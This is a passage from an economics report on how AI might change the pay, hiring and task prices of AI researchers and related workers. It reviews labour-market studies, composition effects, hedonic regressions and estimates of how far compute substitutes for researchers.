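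A lab that expects large profits can raise researchers' pay years before those profits arrive, because investors cover the cost. A change in investors' mood might then affect pay more than any change in what AI can do.

Labs may also pay researchers a share of profits that come from something other than the researchers' skill, which economists call rent sharing. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, model an economy in which AI shifts value from workers' skills to assets such as proprietary data and computing infrastructure. In their model, pay gaps between firms widen relative to gaps within firms if AI is proprietary and firms share much of their profit with staff. A researcher at a lab with many chips could then earn more than an equally good researcher elsewhere, even if both used AI for the same tasks. Chen and Meng present this as a theoretical prediction, not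 a finding about AI labs.

Comparing researchers' pay with that of the lab's accountants and recruiters is a partial check for rent sharing. If everyone's pay rises together, the lab is probably sharing profits or investors' money. This comparison wouldn't detect competition for star researchers, which raises researchers' pay in particular.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Studies of the wider labour market cover far more people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could do the tasks that O*NET lists for each one.

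Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

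This gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, even as the rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell. This matches an argument in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) that a hiring freeze is likely to appear before layoffs or wage cuts but is the hardest of the three to detect, because nobody records the jobs that firms never create.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people have Claude do a task for them or help with their own work. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the share of an occupation's Claude use that was of the first kind. The effect shrank with age, and the second kind of use was not associated with such a decline. This is the closest the study comes to measuring substitutability, but the data describe conversations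 with one company's AI system, which may differ from what employers do.

Base pay differed little by age or exposure. Average pay can mislead when the mix of workers changes, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in more exposed jobs, regardless of age. Starting pay for young hires was not obviously related to exposure. Salary data alone would not have shown the 19 percent gap in employment.

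The steady pay has at least three possible explanations. Firms may be slow to change salaries, or AI may be taking over some simple tasks and some expert ones, with opposite effects on pay. The data also exclude bonuses and shares, which tend to be largest in the well-paid jobs that are most exposed to AI, so pay may have changed in ways the study didn't measure.

Software developers are the closest large group to AI engineers. For a while after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference later narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut back mainly on hiring lower-paid junior developers, which would raise the average pay of the rest.

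Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms hardly changes the main result. This makes the result more convincing for office work but less informative about AI labs. Software hiring slowed after its pandemic boom, and a 2022 change in US tax law stopped firms from immediately deducting research and software development costs. These events can't explain the wider pattern, which remains when software is excluded, but they could still explain much of what happened to software engineers.

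### The dispute over remote work, interest rates and education

The economist David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring seems to have begun falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work, which makes it harder for firms to train junior staff. Steele and Cruz summarise a study by Lambert and Schindler, which examined job postings and new hires in four countries from 2017 to 2025 and found that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did.

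The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do remotely tend to be jobs that AI can help with (the correlation in Lambert and Schindler's data is 0.7). Firms that moved further towards remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI more often in their job postings, perhaps because writing down how a job works makes it easier to give to a remote worker or to AI. If remote work encouraged firms to adopt AI, a regression that controls for remote work may remove part of AI's effect.

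Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Without controls, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth.

| Control added | Difference in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's measure | −15.2 |
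| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically distinguishable from zero) |

Remote work therefore explains little of the gap in these payroll data. Lambert and Schindler instead used online professional profiles and defined junior workers by role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age. Neither measure is clearly better for this question.

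Google economists proposed interest rates as the explanation, according to Fortune (2026). US rates began rising in March 2022, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But the occupations most exposed to rates, such as construction work, tend to be less exposed to AI, and controlling for rate exposure barely changes the estimate. However, the measure of rate exposure relies on episodes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected technology companies.

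Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, since controlling for it halves the gap. If the pandemic damaged young graduates' skills or demand for graduates fell for other reasons, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be particularly good at the written-down knowledge people learn at college, in which case controlling for education removes some of AI's effect from the estimate.

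Two further checks make the 19 percent figure look uncertain as an estimate of AI's effect nationwide. Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, and the first 13 points or so of their 30-point decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. In addition, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points, not clearly different from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. ADP's sample contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole, but that may not explain so large a difference. AI probably contributed to the slowdown in ADP's firms, since the gap kept widening long after the pandemic boom had reversed, but the size of its contribution can't be determined from this study.

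Unemployment figures give little support to the idea of a sudden AI shock. OPB reports that a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis found that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, notes that unemployment has risen over the last three years for young people with and without degrees. If AI were the cause, one would expect it to hurt graduates more, because they are more likely to work in exposed jobs.

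The two sets of findings are compatible, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a sales manager lowers young people's employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. In the ADP data, total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 2 percent, because growth in other jobs made up for most of the loss. A lab could stop hiring junior engineers without any visible effect on graduate unemployment.

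### Junior and senior staff in other data

Most firm-level studies find that junior hiring has weakened. Hosseini and Lichtinger used résumé data on about 65 million US workers to compare firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI with firms that didn't. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at the firms that advertised had fallen by about 9 percent relative to the others. The decline again came from slower hiring, and senior employment showed no break in trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a British study with a similar result for firms highly exposed to AI.

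*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that job postings in South Korea's IT sector fell by 43 percent between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4 percent of the remaining postings were for entry-level jobs. Large companies had long hired new engineers in yearly groups, but the leading ones switched to hiring experienced people as needed. The paper cautions that it is difficult to show that generative AI caused these changes.

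The financial services company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs found the opposite among nearly 22,000 firms. Steele and Cruz report that headcount grew by 10.2 percent over two years at the firms that spent most on AI per employee, mainly in entry-level roles. These firms may have been growing anyway. They also spent only about $33 a month per employee on AI, so they were using it much less than a lab whose AI agents write most of its code.

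### How a change in staff can look like a pay rise

If labs hire fewer juniors, average pay will rise even if no one gets a raise. Suppose a lab has six junior engineers at $150,000 and four senior engineers at $300,000, for an average of $210,000. If four juniors leave and the lab doesn't replace them, the average rises 19 percent to $250,000, although everyone still there earns the same as before. If the lab also cut everyone's pay by 10 percent, the average would be $225,000, still 7 percent higher than at the start.

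This composition effect makes the results of Gan (2026), *Execution and Evaluation*, hard to interpret. Gan distinguishes execution (producing a first version of something) from evaluation (judging whether it is correct and fit for use). Writing experiment code is execution, while choosing an experiment is mostly evaluation, as is much of monitoring a training run. Gan used a language model to score all 19,265 task statements in O*NET for how much execution they involve, then averaged the scores for each occupation. Four people who scored 200 of the statements differed from one another by an average of 24 points out of 100, but the model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores.

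Between 2019 and 2025, employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations with more execution work, but mean wages grew faster. The wage coefficient is 0.102 across 281 occupations, so if one occupation's execution share was 10 percentage points higher than another's, its mean wage grew by about 1 percent more over the six years. Its employment grew by about 7 percent less.

Autor and Thompson's theory predicts fewer workers at higher pay when an occupation loses its simpler tasks. But a change in the mix of workers could easily produce a difference of this size by itself. If an occupation of 100 people with the same pay and mix as the lab above lost seven juniors, its mean wage would rise by about 2 percent, twice Gan's estimate. Gan lists a change in mix among several possible explanations, along with a scarcity premium for human execution and a change in the tasks themselves, and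 notes that mean wages aren't enough to distinguish between them.

AI may not be the reason employment has grown more slowly in execution-heavy occupations. The difference dates back to at least 2012, and Gan finds no break in the pattern after 2022. Most of the difference is between broad families of occupations, such as office support and healthcare. When Gan compares occupations within the same family, the employment coefficient shrinks from about −0.70 to −0.14 and is no longer statistically significant.

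A lab could remove composition effects from its pay series by giving each group of staff a fixed weight. In the example, if juniors counted for 60 percent and seniors for 40 percent in every period, average pay would stay the same before the pay cut and fall by 10 percent after it. The lab could also follow the same people over time, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with stayers. But the engineers who stay may be the ones the lab most wanted to keep, and neither method captures juniors it never hired.

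### The spread of pay as an indicator

Chan and colleagues suggest that labs track the distribution of researchers' performance. Possible proxies are salaries, completed goals, code contributions and the computing budgets that researchers control. If the distribution widened, AI tools might have become powerful enough to create large differences between people who use them well and people who don't.

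Chen and Meng's model implies the reverse for many tasks. If AI gives everyone the same draft to start from, it adds the same amount to everyone's output, and relative differences shrink. In one customer support study they cite, AI raised novices' problem resolution rate by 35 percent and made no difference to the best workers. They also cite evidence that more able people gain more on tasks beyond AI's competence. AI could therefore narrow the gap between researchers in monitoring and widen it in choosing experiments.

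The two effects can cancel out in total pay. The table gives the pay of two engineers, in thousands of dollars a year, assuming each earns the value of their work.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, before AI | 60 | 100 | 1.67 |
| Choosing, before AI | 60 | 100 | 1.67 |
| **Total, before AI** | **120** | **200** | **1.67** |
| Monitoring, with AI | 100 | 140 | 1.40 |
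| Choosing, with AI | 80 | 160 | 2.00 |
| **Total, with AI** | **180** | **300** | **1.67** |

Both tasks have changed a great deal, but the relative pay gap is the same. If the engineers had spent more of their time on monitoring, the gap would have narrowed. Chen and Meng use US occupational wage data for 2019 to 2023 to illustrate why such data can't test their predictions. The effect on an occupation is a weighted average across its tasks, and the mix of tasks determines even its direction. A test would need to follow workers within the same occupation and the same task over time, and Chen and Meng note that no such data exist at scale.

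Salaries may also become a worse proxy for performance as AI improves. Chen and Meng predict, in a claim so far untested, that when AI makes people's work look more alike, employers will find it harder to judge ability from results and will rely more on credentials. If this happened in labs, a researcher's pay would depend more on her doctorate or previous employer and less on her current contribution.

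### Headcount as an indicator

Headcount avoids the problem of valuing shares, and labs' personnel departments already have the figures. Chan and colleagues recommend counting AI researchers by seniority and team, excluding staff who build products on top of existing models and business staff such as those in legal and marketing. Outsiders can estimate some of these numbers from LinkedIn. If a few people with AI could do most of the research, labs would probably employ fewer researchers.

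But headcount also depends on funding, the job market and strategy changes, and it may be slow to reflect automation. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a lab might keep hiring while people still have to set the direction of research. A lab that doubled its research staff in a year might have automated nothing, or it might have automated half their tasks and found more people useful for the rest.

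Counting new hires by seniority would probably reveal a change sooner than tracking total headcount, because in both the ADP and the résumé data firms adjusted by hiring fewer juniors. Suppose a lab of 1,000 researchers loses 100 a year and normally replaces them with 60 juniors and 40 seniors. If it stops hiring juniors, junior hiring falls by 100 percent, but headcount falls by only 6 percent in the first year, which hiring for a new project could easily hide. Even a halt in junior hiring might not be due to automation, since the lab might have decided that it no longer had time to train people.

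## Estimating the price of single tasks

A single salary is consistent with many task prices, as in the earlier example of the engineer who earned $6,000 a week. To find the price of one task, an economist therefore has to compare people who divide their time differently. Economists can compare thousands of people at once using hedonic regression, which they also use to estimate what buyers pay for an extra bedroom from the prices of whole houses.

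### From two wages to two task prices

The regression relates the logarithm of each person's wage to the share of time she spends on each task:

log wage = constant + b₁ × (share of time on task 1) + b₂ × (share of time on task 2) + … + controls

The controls account for differences between workers, such as age and experience, and between firms. Because the shares add up to 1, the economist leaves out one task, and each coefficient gives the price of another task relative to the omitted one.

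Suppose an operator who monitors training runs all day earns $50 an hour, and an engineer who splits her time equally between monitoring and choosing experiments earns $100 an hour. These figures are invented, as are the later ones about operators, engineers and labs. With monitoring as the omitted task, the coefficient on choosing experiments is log(100 / 50) / 0.5, or about 1.39. Moving half of one's time from monitoring to choosing experiments doubles the wage, so moving the other half would double it again, to $200. An hour of choosing experiments is therefore worth four times as much as an hour of monitoring.

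That answer depends on using logarithms. If a wage were the average of the two hourly prices, weighted by time, the price of choosing experiments would be $150, because $100 is halfway between $50 and $150. The logarithmic form suits jobs in which each task multiplies the value of the others, while the plain average suits jobs in which the values of the tasks add up. Data from two jobs can't show which form is right, but data from a third might. Someone who spent three quarters of her time choosing experiments would earn about $141 an hour under the logarithmic form and $125 under the plain average.

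Either way, the result is the price of an hour, whereas a task price is for a unit of output. If an operator earning $50 an hour spends 20 hours monitoring a run, the price of a monitored run is $1,000. If AI tools cut the time to 5 hours and the wage stays the same, the price falls to $250, but the regression estimate doesn't change. Estimating the task price also requires a count of the runs.

The method fails altogether if everyone has the same mix of tasks. If every engineer in a lab spent half her time monitoring, many pairs of prices for monitoring and other work would fit the wages equally well.

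### When abler workers do the better-paid tasks

Labs don't assign people to tasks at random. Suppose the engineer is better at everything and would earn 25 percent more than the operator in any job. A worker of the operator's ability would then earn $80 an hour in the engineer's job, not $100. The job itself therefore raises pay by a factor of 80 / 50 = 1.6, and a full-time chooser of the operator's ability would earn 50 × 1.6² = $128. The regression gave $200 because it included the engineer's ability in the price of choosing. The 25 percent difference in ability caused a 56 percent error because the engineer spends only half her time choosing, and extrapolating to full time squares the ratio (1.25² ≈ 1.56).

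Following people who change jobs removes this bias. If the operator moves into the engineer's job, her wage rises from $50 to $80. Her general ability hasn't changed, so the calculation gives the correct $128. But people don't change jobs at random either. An operator may get the new job because she has an unusual talent for choosing experiments, in which case her raise overstates what an ordinary operator could earn there.

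Estimated changes in task prices are more reliable than estimated levels as long as sorting stays the same. Suppose the true price of choosing falls 22 percent, from 2.56 times the price of monitoring to 2 times. If the difference in ability stays at 25 percent, the estimate also falls 22 percent, from 4 to about 3.1.

Automation could easily change who does what, though. If AI takes over some monitoring and the lab keeps only its most skilled operators, who are as good as the engineers, the remaining operators earn $62.50 an hour. The estimated price of monitoring then rises by 25 percent, even as AI replaces people who did it. The estimated ratio falls from 4 to 2.56, although neither true price has changed. The same kind of composition effect distorts average salaries.

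### Task values in US payroll records

ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab are trying to estimate task values for US jobs. *AI and the great job unbundling* (Brynjolfsson and Richardson, 2026) described the plan at the World Economic Forum in January. Payroll records show what people earn but not what they do, so the project takes the tasks from job postings. A language-processing system matches each posting by meaning to O*NET's descriptions of work activities, much as Autor and Thompson matched old and new task descriptions. A hedonic regression then relates the activities to pay.

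The full map of task values was still unfinished in May 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed ADP's chief economist for *Nela Richardson has a rare window into how AI is changing work*. Richardson and Wang (2026) published the first results later that year in *Unbundling jobs*, describing them as an early proof of concept. They started with more than 5 million postings linked to over 9 million workers and selected about 7,000 workers in certain IT jobs at more than 600 employers. The sample contains over 20,000 worker-years from 2019 to 2025. Their regression covers 25 activities and controls for age, gender, year and company.

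The table shows the activities closest to AI research, along with the others that lost value.

| O*NET activity | Associated pay | Listed as losing value in 2023–2025, compared with 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scientific or technical activities | Higher | No |
| Develop models of systems, processes, or products | Higher | Yes |
| Explain technical details of products or services | Higher | Yes |
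| Monitor operation of computer or information technologies | Lower | No |
| Analyze performance of systems or equipment | Lower | No |
| Diagnose system or equipment problems | Lower | Yes |
| Document technical designs, procedures, or activities | Not listed | Yes |
| Set up computer systems, networks, or other information systems | Not listed | Yes |

Monitoring a training run combines two of these activities, monitoring and diagnosis. Both go with lower pay, but only diagnosis is on the list of activities that lost value. Choosing an experiment has no close match. The nearest is directing scientific or technical activities, which goes with higher pay and isn't on the list of declines. It is tempting to conclude that AI is making routine work cheaper and leaving judgment alone. But developing models is also well paid, and it did lose value. (The activity's description is broad enough to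 cover a simulation of a factory as well as a machine-learning system.)

Richardson and Wang don't give the size of any premium or decline, so a task that "declined in value" may have lost 1 percent or 20. Ellison's press account, *AI Is Devaluing Specific Tasks Within Jobs* (2026), makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It cites a sample of 25,000 firms and 4.6 million matched workers, and reports that design and evaluation tasks are keeping or gaining value. The original report doesn't mention this sample and lists only losses. The sample figures may come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), a related project that tracks employment in a fixed set of ADP firms.

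A more basic problem is that the regression uses indicators of whether a job includes a task, not the share of time spent on it. In the example, jobs that include choosing experiments pay $100 and jobs without it pay $50, so the regression estimates a 100 percent premium for choosing. Suppose AI then takes over some of the engineer's monitoring, and she spends three quarters of her working time on choosing instead of half. If the hourly price of each task stays the same, she earns $141, and the estimated premium rises to 183 percent. An economist with only the indicators would think that choosing had become more valuable, when the engineer was only spending more time on it.

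Job postings may also be out of date. An engineer hired in 2021 to diagnose faults may now leave most of that work to AI, but the posting she was hired through still lists it. The comparison of periods also can't separate the effect of AI from that of the slump in software hiring after the pandemic, which may have lowered pay for some IT tasks more than others.

Despite these problems, the study shows that economists can link individual tasks to payroll data. Applying the method to AI research would require data on far more AI researchers and descriptions of their work that go beyond O*NET's categories.

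### Why colleagues on the same pay can gain or lose

Hedonic regression assigns one price to each task. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) instead gives each person a separate skill level for each task. In this model, a person's log wage is a constant for the occupation plus a weighted average of her log skills, where the weights are the shares of time the occupation devotes to each task. When AI takes over a task, people divide the freed time among the remaining tasks in the same proportions as before.

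Everyone in the occupation then experiences some common change in pay, which depends on AI's productivity and the price of what the occupation produces. The change also has an individual part:

individual change in log wage = share of time on the automated task × (average log skill at the remaining tasks − log skill at the automated task)

Suppose two engineers each split their time equally between choosing experiments and monitoring runs. The first produces 20 percent more than average when choosing and 20 percent less when monitoring, and the opposite is true of the second. They earn the same salary. If AI takes over monitoring, the first engineer's pay rises by about 22 percent and the second's falls by about 18 percent, not counting any change in pay common to both. Payroll records from before the automation wouldn't show whose pay was going to fall.

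To estimate such skills, Freund and Mann use the work histories of about 6,000 Americans between 1979 and 2018. In their example, economists and software engineers both write code, but economists also write text. If someone has worked in both jobs, her wage as a software engineer indicates how well she codes, and her wage as an economist then indicates how well she writes. If she has only been an economist, that suggests she isn't good enough at coding for a switch to pay off. Freund and Mann group about 19,000 O*NET task statements into 38 clusters and use a language model to estimate how people in each of 93 occupations divide their time among these clusters.

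Freund and Mann's results have changed between versions. In the October 2025 version, they had AI completely automate one cluster, "processing and analyzing records". Average wages rose most in the occupations that spent the most time on it, such as financial clerks. But people already in those occupations lost money on average. Many of the people best at processing records left, and people better at dealing with customers and coordinating work replaced them.

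The 2026 version allows the prices of what occupations produce to adjust, and has AI automate part of each cluster in proportion to its exposure. Average wages rise for people in moderately exposed occupations and fall for those in highly exposed ones. AI frees people to concentrate on what they do best when exposure is low, but takes over that work when exposure is high. People who stay in highly exposed occupations see both the largest gains and the largest losses. Those who lose stay because the other jobs they would likely take rely on the same skills and have also lost value. The model also predicts a lower return to analytical skills and a higher return to social ones.

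AI researchers are likely to have strong analytical skills, which would put them among the losers. But they also differ from one another, and the model implies that these differences matter. In McKay (2026), *How much of your job will AI take over?*, Freund gives the example of economics research, which should attract more people who are good at coming up with ideas if the tedious parts of mathematics become less important. Similarly, a lab whose AI agents write the experiment code might start to hire people it would once have rejected for weak programming. Average pay for the job could then rise while pay for the best programmers fell.

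How far the projections apply to labs depends on two assumptions. Freund and Mann set the elasticity of substitution between tasks within an occupation at 1, which rules out the case where choosing experiments, which research still needs, becomes more valuable once monitoring is abundant. They also assume that AI is only just productive enough to be worth using. If AI could monitor a lab's runs at a tenth of the human price, the lab would gain much more, and some of the gain could go to its engineers.

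The model also fits existing wages only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.49 between its average wages for occupations and the actual ones. Its results are projections from past careers, so they don't measure how pay changed after AI arrived.

### Prices and hours in freelance work

Clients on freelance platforms state what they will pay for a particular project, so economists don't need to infer its price from a salary. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared AI-related job posts on Upwork with other posts. They used a language model to identify the AI-related posts, which asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI's output. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in showing that AI creates work for freelancers.

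Fixed-price budgets were about 70 percent higher in AI-related posts, and 52 percent higher after adjusting for the category of work and the month. Hourly rates were only about 9 percent higher before the adjustment and 1.5 percent higher after it. But clients who hired by the hour bought about 41 percent more hours over the first 90 days when the work was AI-related.

The hourly figures imply that clients spent about 43 percent more on AI-related contracts (1.015 × 1.41 = 1.43). This is fairly close to the 52 percent difference in fixed-price budgets, although the two kinds of contract may differ in other ways. Most of the extra money therefore seems to pay for more work rather than a higher hourly rate. An analyst who saw only the budgets might report a large premium for AI skills.

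Chin and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't identify a causal effect. Clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI skills, and they would have had large budgets anyway. The prices are also what clients offered, which may differ from what they paid.

An hourly rate also can't show whether a task has become cheaper because AI cuts the time it takes. That would require fixed prices for the same kind of project over several years. The budgets in the Upwork study can't be used for this because the posts describe projects of different sizes.

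The study also compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients pay freelancers to do. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 categories of work fit a simple pattern of substitution, in which categories relatively common in ChatGPT use lost share on Upwork and relatively uncommon ones gained it. Content writing is the clearest case, since its postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. The results for software development are mixed. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, web development's share of posts fell by 2 percentage points while mobile development's rose by 2.3, so "software" may be too broad a category for estimating substitutability.

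Chin and colleagues cite earlier, more direct evidence of harm from Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), who found that employment and earnings fell among freelancers in categories more exposed to generative AI. That study covered a short period after ChatGPT's launch, when models were far weaker than today's, so it is mainly of historical interest. A later study by Yiu and colleagues found that exposed freelancers moved away from their previous fields and bid on higher-value contracts, though specialised skills made this harder for some.

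Such moves change who is left in each field, so composition effects can also affect average freelance prices. Earlier Upwork research, also cited by Chin and colleagues, suggests that small tasks done with AI have become more common but pay less, while demand has grown for complex services that include reviewing and correcting AI's work. This is roughly the split between monitoring and choosing that one would expect if AI took over monitoring, but clients on Upwork mostly buy ordinary business services.

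### Contract prices for AI research tasks

Frontier labs rarely pay contractors to choose experiments. A contractor would need to know the lab's unpublished results, and the lab would have to trust them with computing power worth far more than their fee. A few other tasks are easier to sell separately. Labs sometimes pay outsiders to label data, write questions for evaluating models, or optimise kernels, the small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip.

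Public information on such contracts is harder to use than freelance data. The Upwork study, for instance, treats AI support, training and labelling as one type of work, but doesn't report prices for that work separately. We would also have to interpret the prices carefully, because what labs buy changes as their models improve.

Suppose a lab buys 10,000 simple data labels at $0.50 each and 100 expert labels at $50 each, an average of $0.99 per label. A year later, AI produces all the simple labels, and the lab buys only the 100 expert ones. The average price has risen about fiftyfold, although neither kind of label costs more than before. The average price of evaluation questions could rise in the same way, because questions that today's models answer easily are of little use to the lab, and someone has to write harder ones. A price series would have to hold difficulty constant, for example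 by tracking what a lab pays for questions that a typical doctoral student could write in an hour.

Kernel optimisation has a clearer measure of output, because the lab can time the program before and after. But the value of a faster kernel depends on how much the lab uses it. A kernel that cuts computing costs by 10 percent saves $5 million for a lab that spends $50 million on the affected computations, and $50 million for a lab that spends $500 million. A growing lab might therefore pay more for the same improvement even if AI could do an increasing share of the work. If many contractors, or an AI system, could make the improvement, competition should keep the price closer to the cost of doing the work.

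Labs are most likely to contract out tasks that they can specify in advance and check on delivery. Those properties also make a task easier to automate, so prices for outsourced work may fall before prices for work done in-house. A fall would be useful early evidence of automation, but it would probably exaggerate how much of a lab's research AI had taken over.

Experts can estimate the price of tasks that nobody sells. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI systems on office work, gets prices for about 20 percent of its tasks from practitioners who had outsourced similar work online. For the rest, three experts estimate a price independently, and the procedure discards one estimate if it is far from the other two. For example, if three engineers priced the monitoring of a run at $900, $1,100 and $4,000, the result would be $1,000, the average of the first two.

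Such estimates could fill gaps in a list of tasks, but they are weak evidence that a task's price has changed, because the experts base them partly on typical pay for the occupation. If AI cut the market price of monitoring to $100 while engineers' salaries stayed the same, experts might keep estimating $1,000 for years.

The price of AI's own work is no easier to measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tries to measure it with a hedonic regression on AI services, and gets a price per completed task by multiplying each model's posted price by the amount of text the model generates on a fixed set of tests. The estimates for periods between April 2025 and July 2026 are too imprecise to distinguish a rise from a fall, partly because the data cover only 14 of the 87 models relevant to the comparison. Posted prices also leave out the time people spend checking the results, which a lab would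 have to add from its own records to get its cost per accepted result.

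## Company spending on researchers and compute

Labs buy few research tasks from outsiders, but they spend a great deal on their own researchers and on chips. How they divide spending between the two could show whether computing power is replacing research labour. Economists have estimated how readily labs substitute one for the other. Their estimates range from very readily to not at all, partly because labs don't publish how much compute their research uses. Outsiders know even less about what labs spend on running AI systems that do research.

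### Opposite answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate for frontier labs. Their data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. If a lab gets its research done as cheaply as possible, its mix of inputs depends on their relative price:

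log (research compute ÷ staff) = σ × log (wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, rather than between two tasks as in the two-task lab. Each lab has its own constant, so the estimate relies on changes within each lab over time.

The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. If labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, compute per researcher rises about sixfold. If it becomes ten times as expensive, compute per researcher rises about 380-fold (10^2.58). Spending on compute relative to staff then rises only about 38-fold, because each unit of compute costs a tenth as much relative to labour.

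Researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest models rather than just more compute, because results from small experiments don't always carry over. Each such experiment takes more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated another version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This adds the log of training compute to the regression and lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

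Suppose AI agents multiplied a lab's research labour by 100 while its experimental compute stayed the same. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort would rise about 35-fold if σ were 2.58 and not at all if it were zero.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions in several ways. The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Input is compute | Input is near-frontier experiments |
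|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to predict the price ratio | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of 0.89 implies that researchers and compute are complements, while 1.49 implies that they are substitutes. Neither estimate is clearly different from 1, the dividing line between the two. The standard errors are also less reliable than they look, because they are clustered by lab and there are only four labs.

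A bigger problem is that most of the variation comes from a few trends. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over the decade, and labs bought much more of it per employee. The regression attributes the whole increase to the price, but labs also learned during those years that larger models perform better, and they might have bought far more compute even if its price had never fallen. Using local wages to predict the price ratio helps if something specific to a lab affects both its pay and its use of compute, but not much if local wages were also rising while labs scaled up.

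The staff and pay data are rough as well. The headcounts include everyone from researchers to sales staff. Average pay comes from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The other pay figures come from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. Where Whitfill and Wu had only salaries, they assumed that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay. A constant error in that percentage wouldn't affect σ. But if share awards grew faster than salaries, labour costs rose more than measured, and the estimate of 2.58 is too high.

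### How a fixed ratio removes research compute from the data

Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute. They used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every lab in every year. If we put that assumption into the near-frontier version, the regression becomes:

log (⅓ × training compute ÷ staff) = σ × log (wage ÷ price of compute) + b × log (training compute) + constant

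Training compute now appears on both sides. Moving it to the right changes b and the constant but leaves σ alone:

−log (staff) = σ × log (wage ÷ price of compute) + (b − 1) × log (training compute) + constant

Research compute has dropped out, so the estimate of −0.10 only describes how headcount moved with the relative price of labour, for a given amount of training compute. It implies that when labour became ten times as expensive relative to compute, labs had about 26 percent more staff. This relationship is weak, and if labs had been substituting compute for labour, they would have had fewer staff, not more.

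The data always put research compute at a third of training compute, so the regression misses any change in the ratio between them. Suppose the relative price of labour rises tenfold, and a lab responds by running ten times as many experiments with the same staff and the same training compute. The true elasticity, σ, is 1, because research compute per researcher rose in proportion to the price. But the data would show no change in research compute, so the regression would estimate σ as zero.

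Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that they in effect assume a constant number of near-frontier experiments, which could make this estimate badly wrong. They also suggest that if the 2.58 came from a correct model, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed it. That test isn't informative because training compute is also the numerator of the quantity they are trying to explain, so adding it would probably have changed the estimate even if the original model had been right.

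The 2.58 estimate also relies on the fixed ratio. It describes how training compute grew relative to headcount as chips became cheaper, and it applies to research only if research compute grew at the same rate. The regressions therefore do not establish the elasticity. Near-frontier experiments may well limit progress, but the case for that rests on how researchers work, not on the −0.10 estimate.

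### Computer vision and the missing estimate for AI labour

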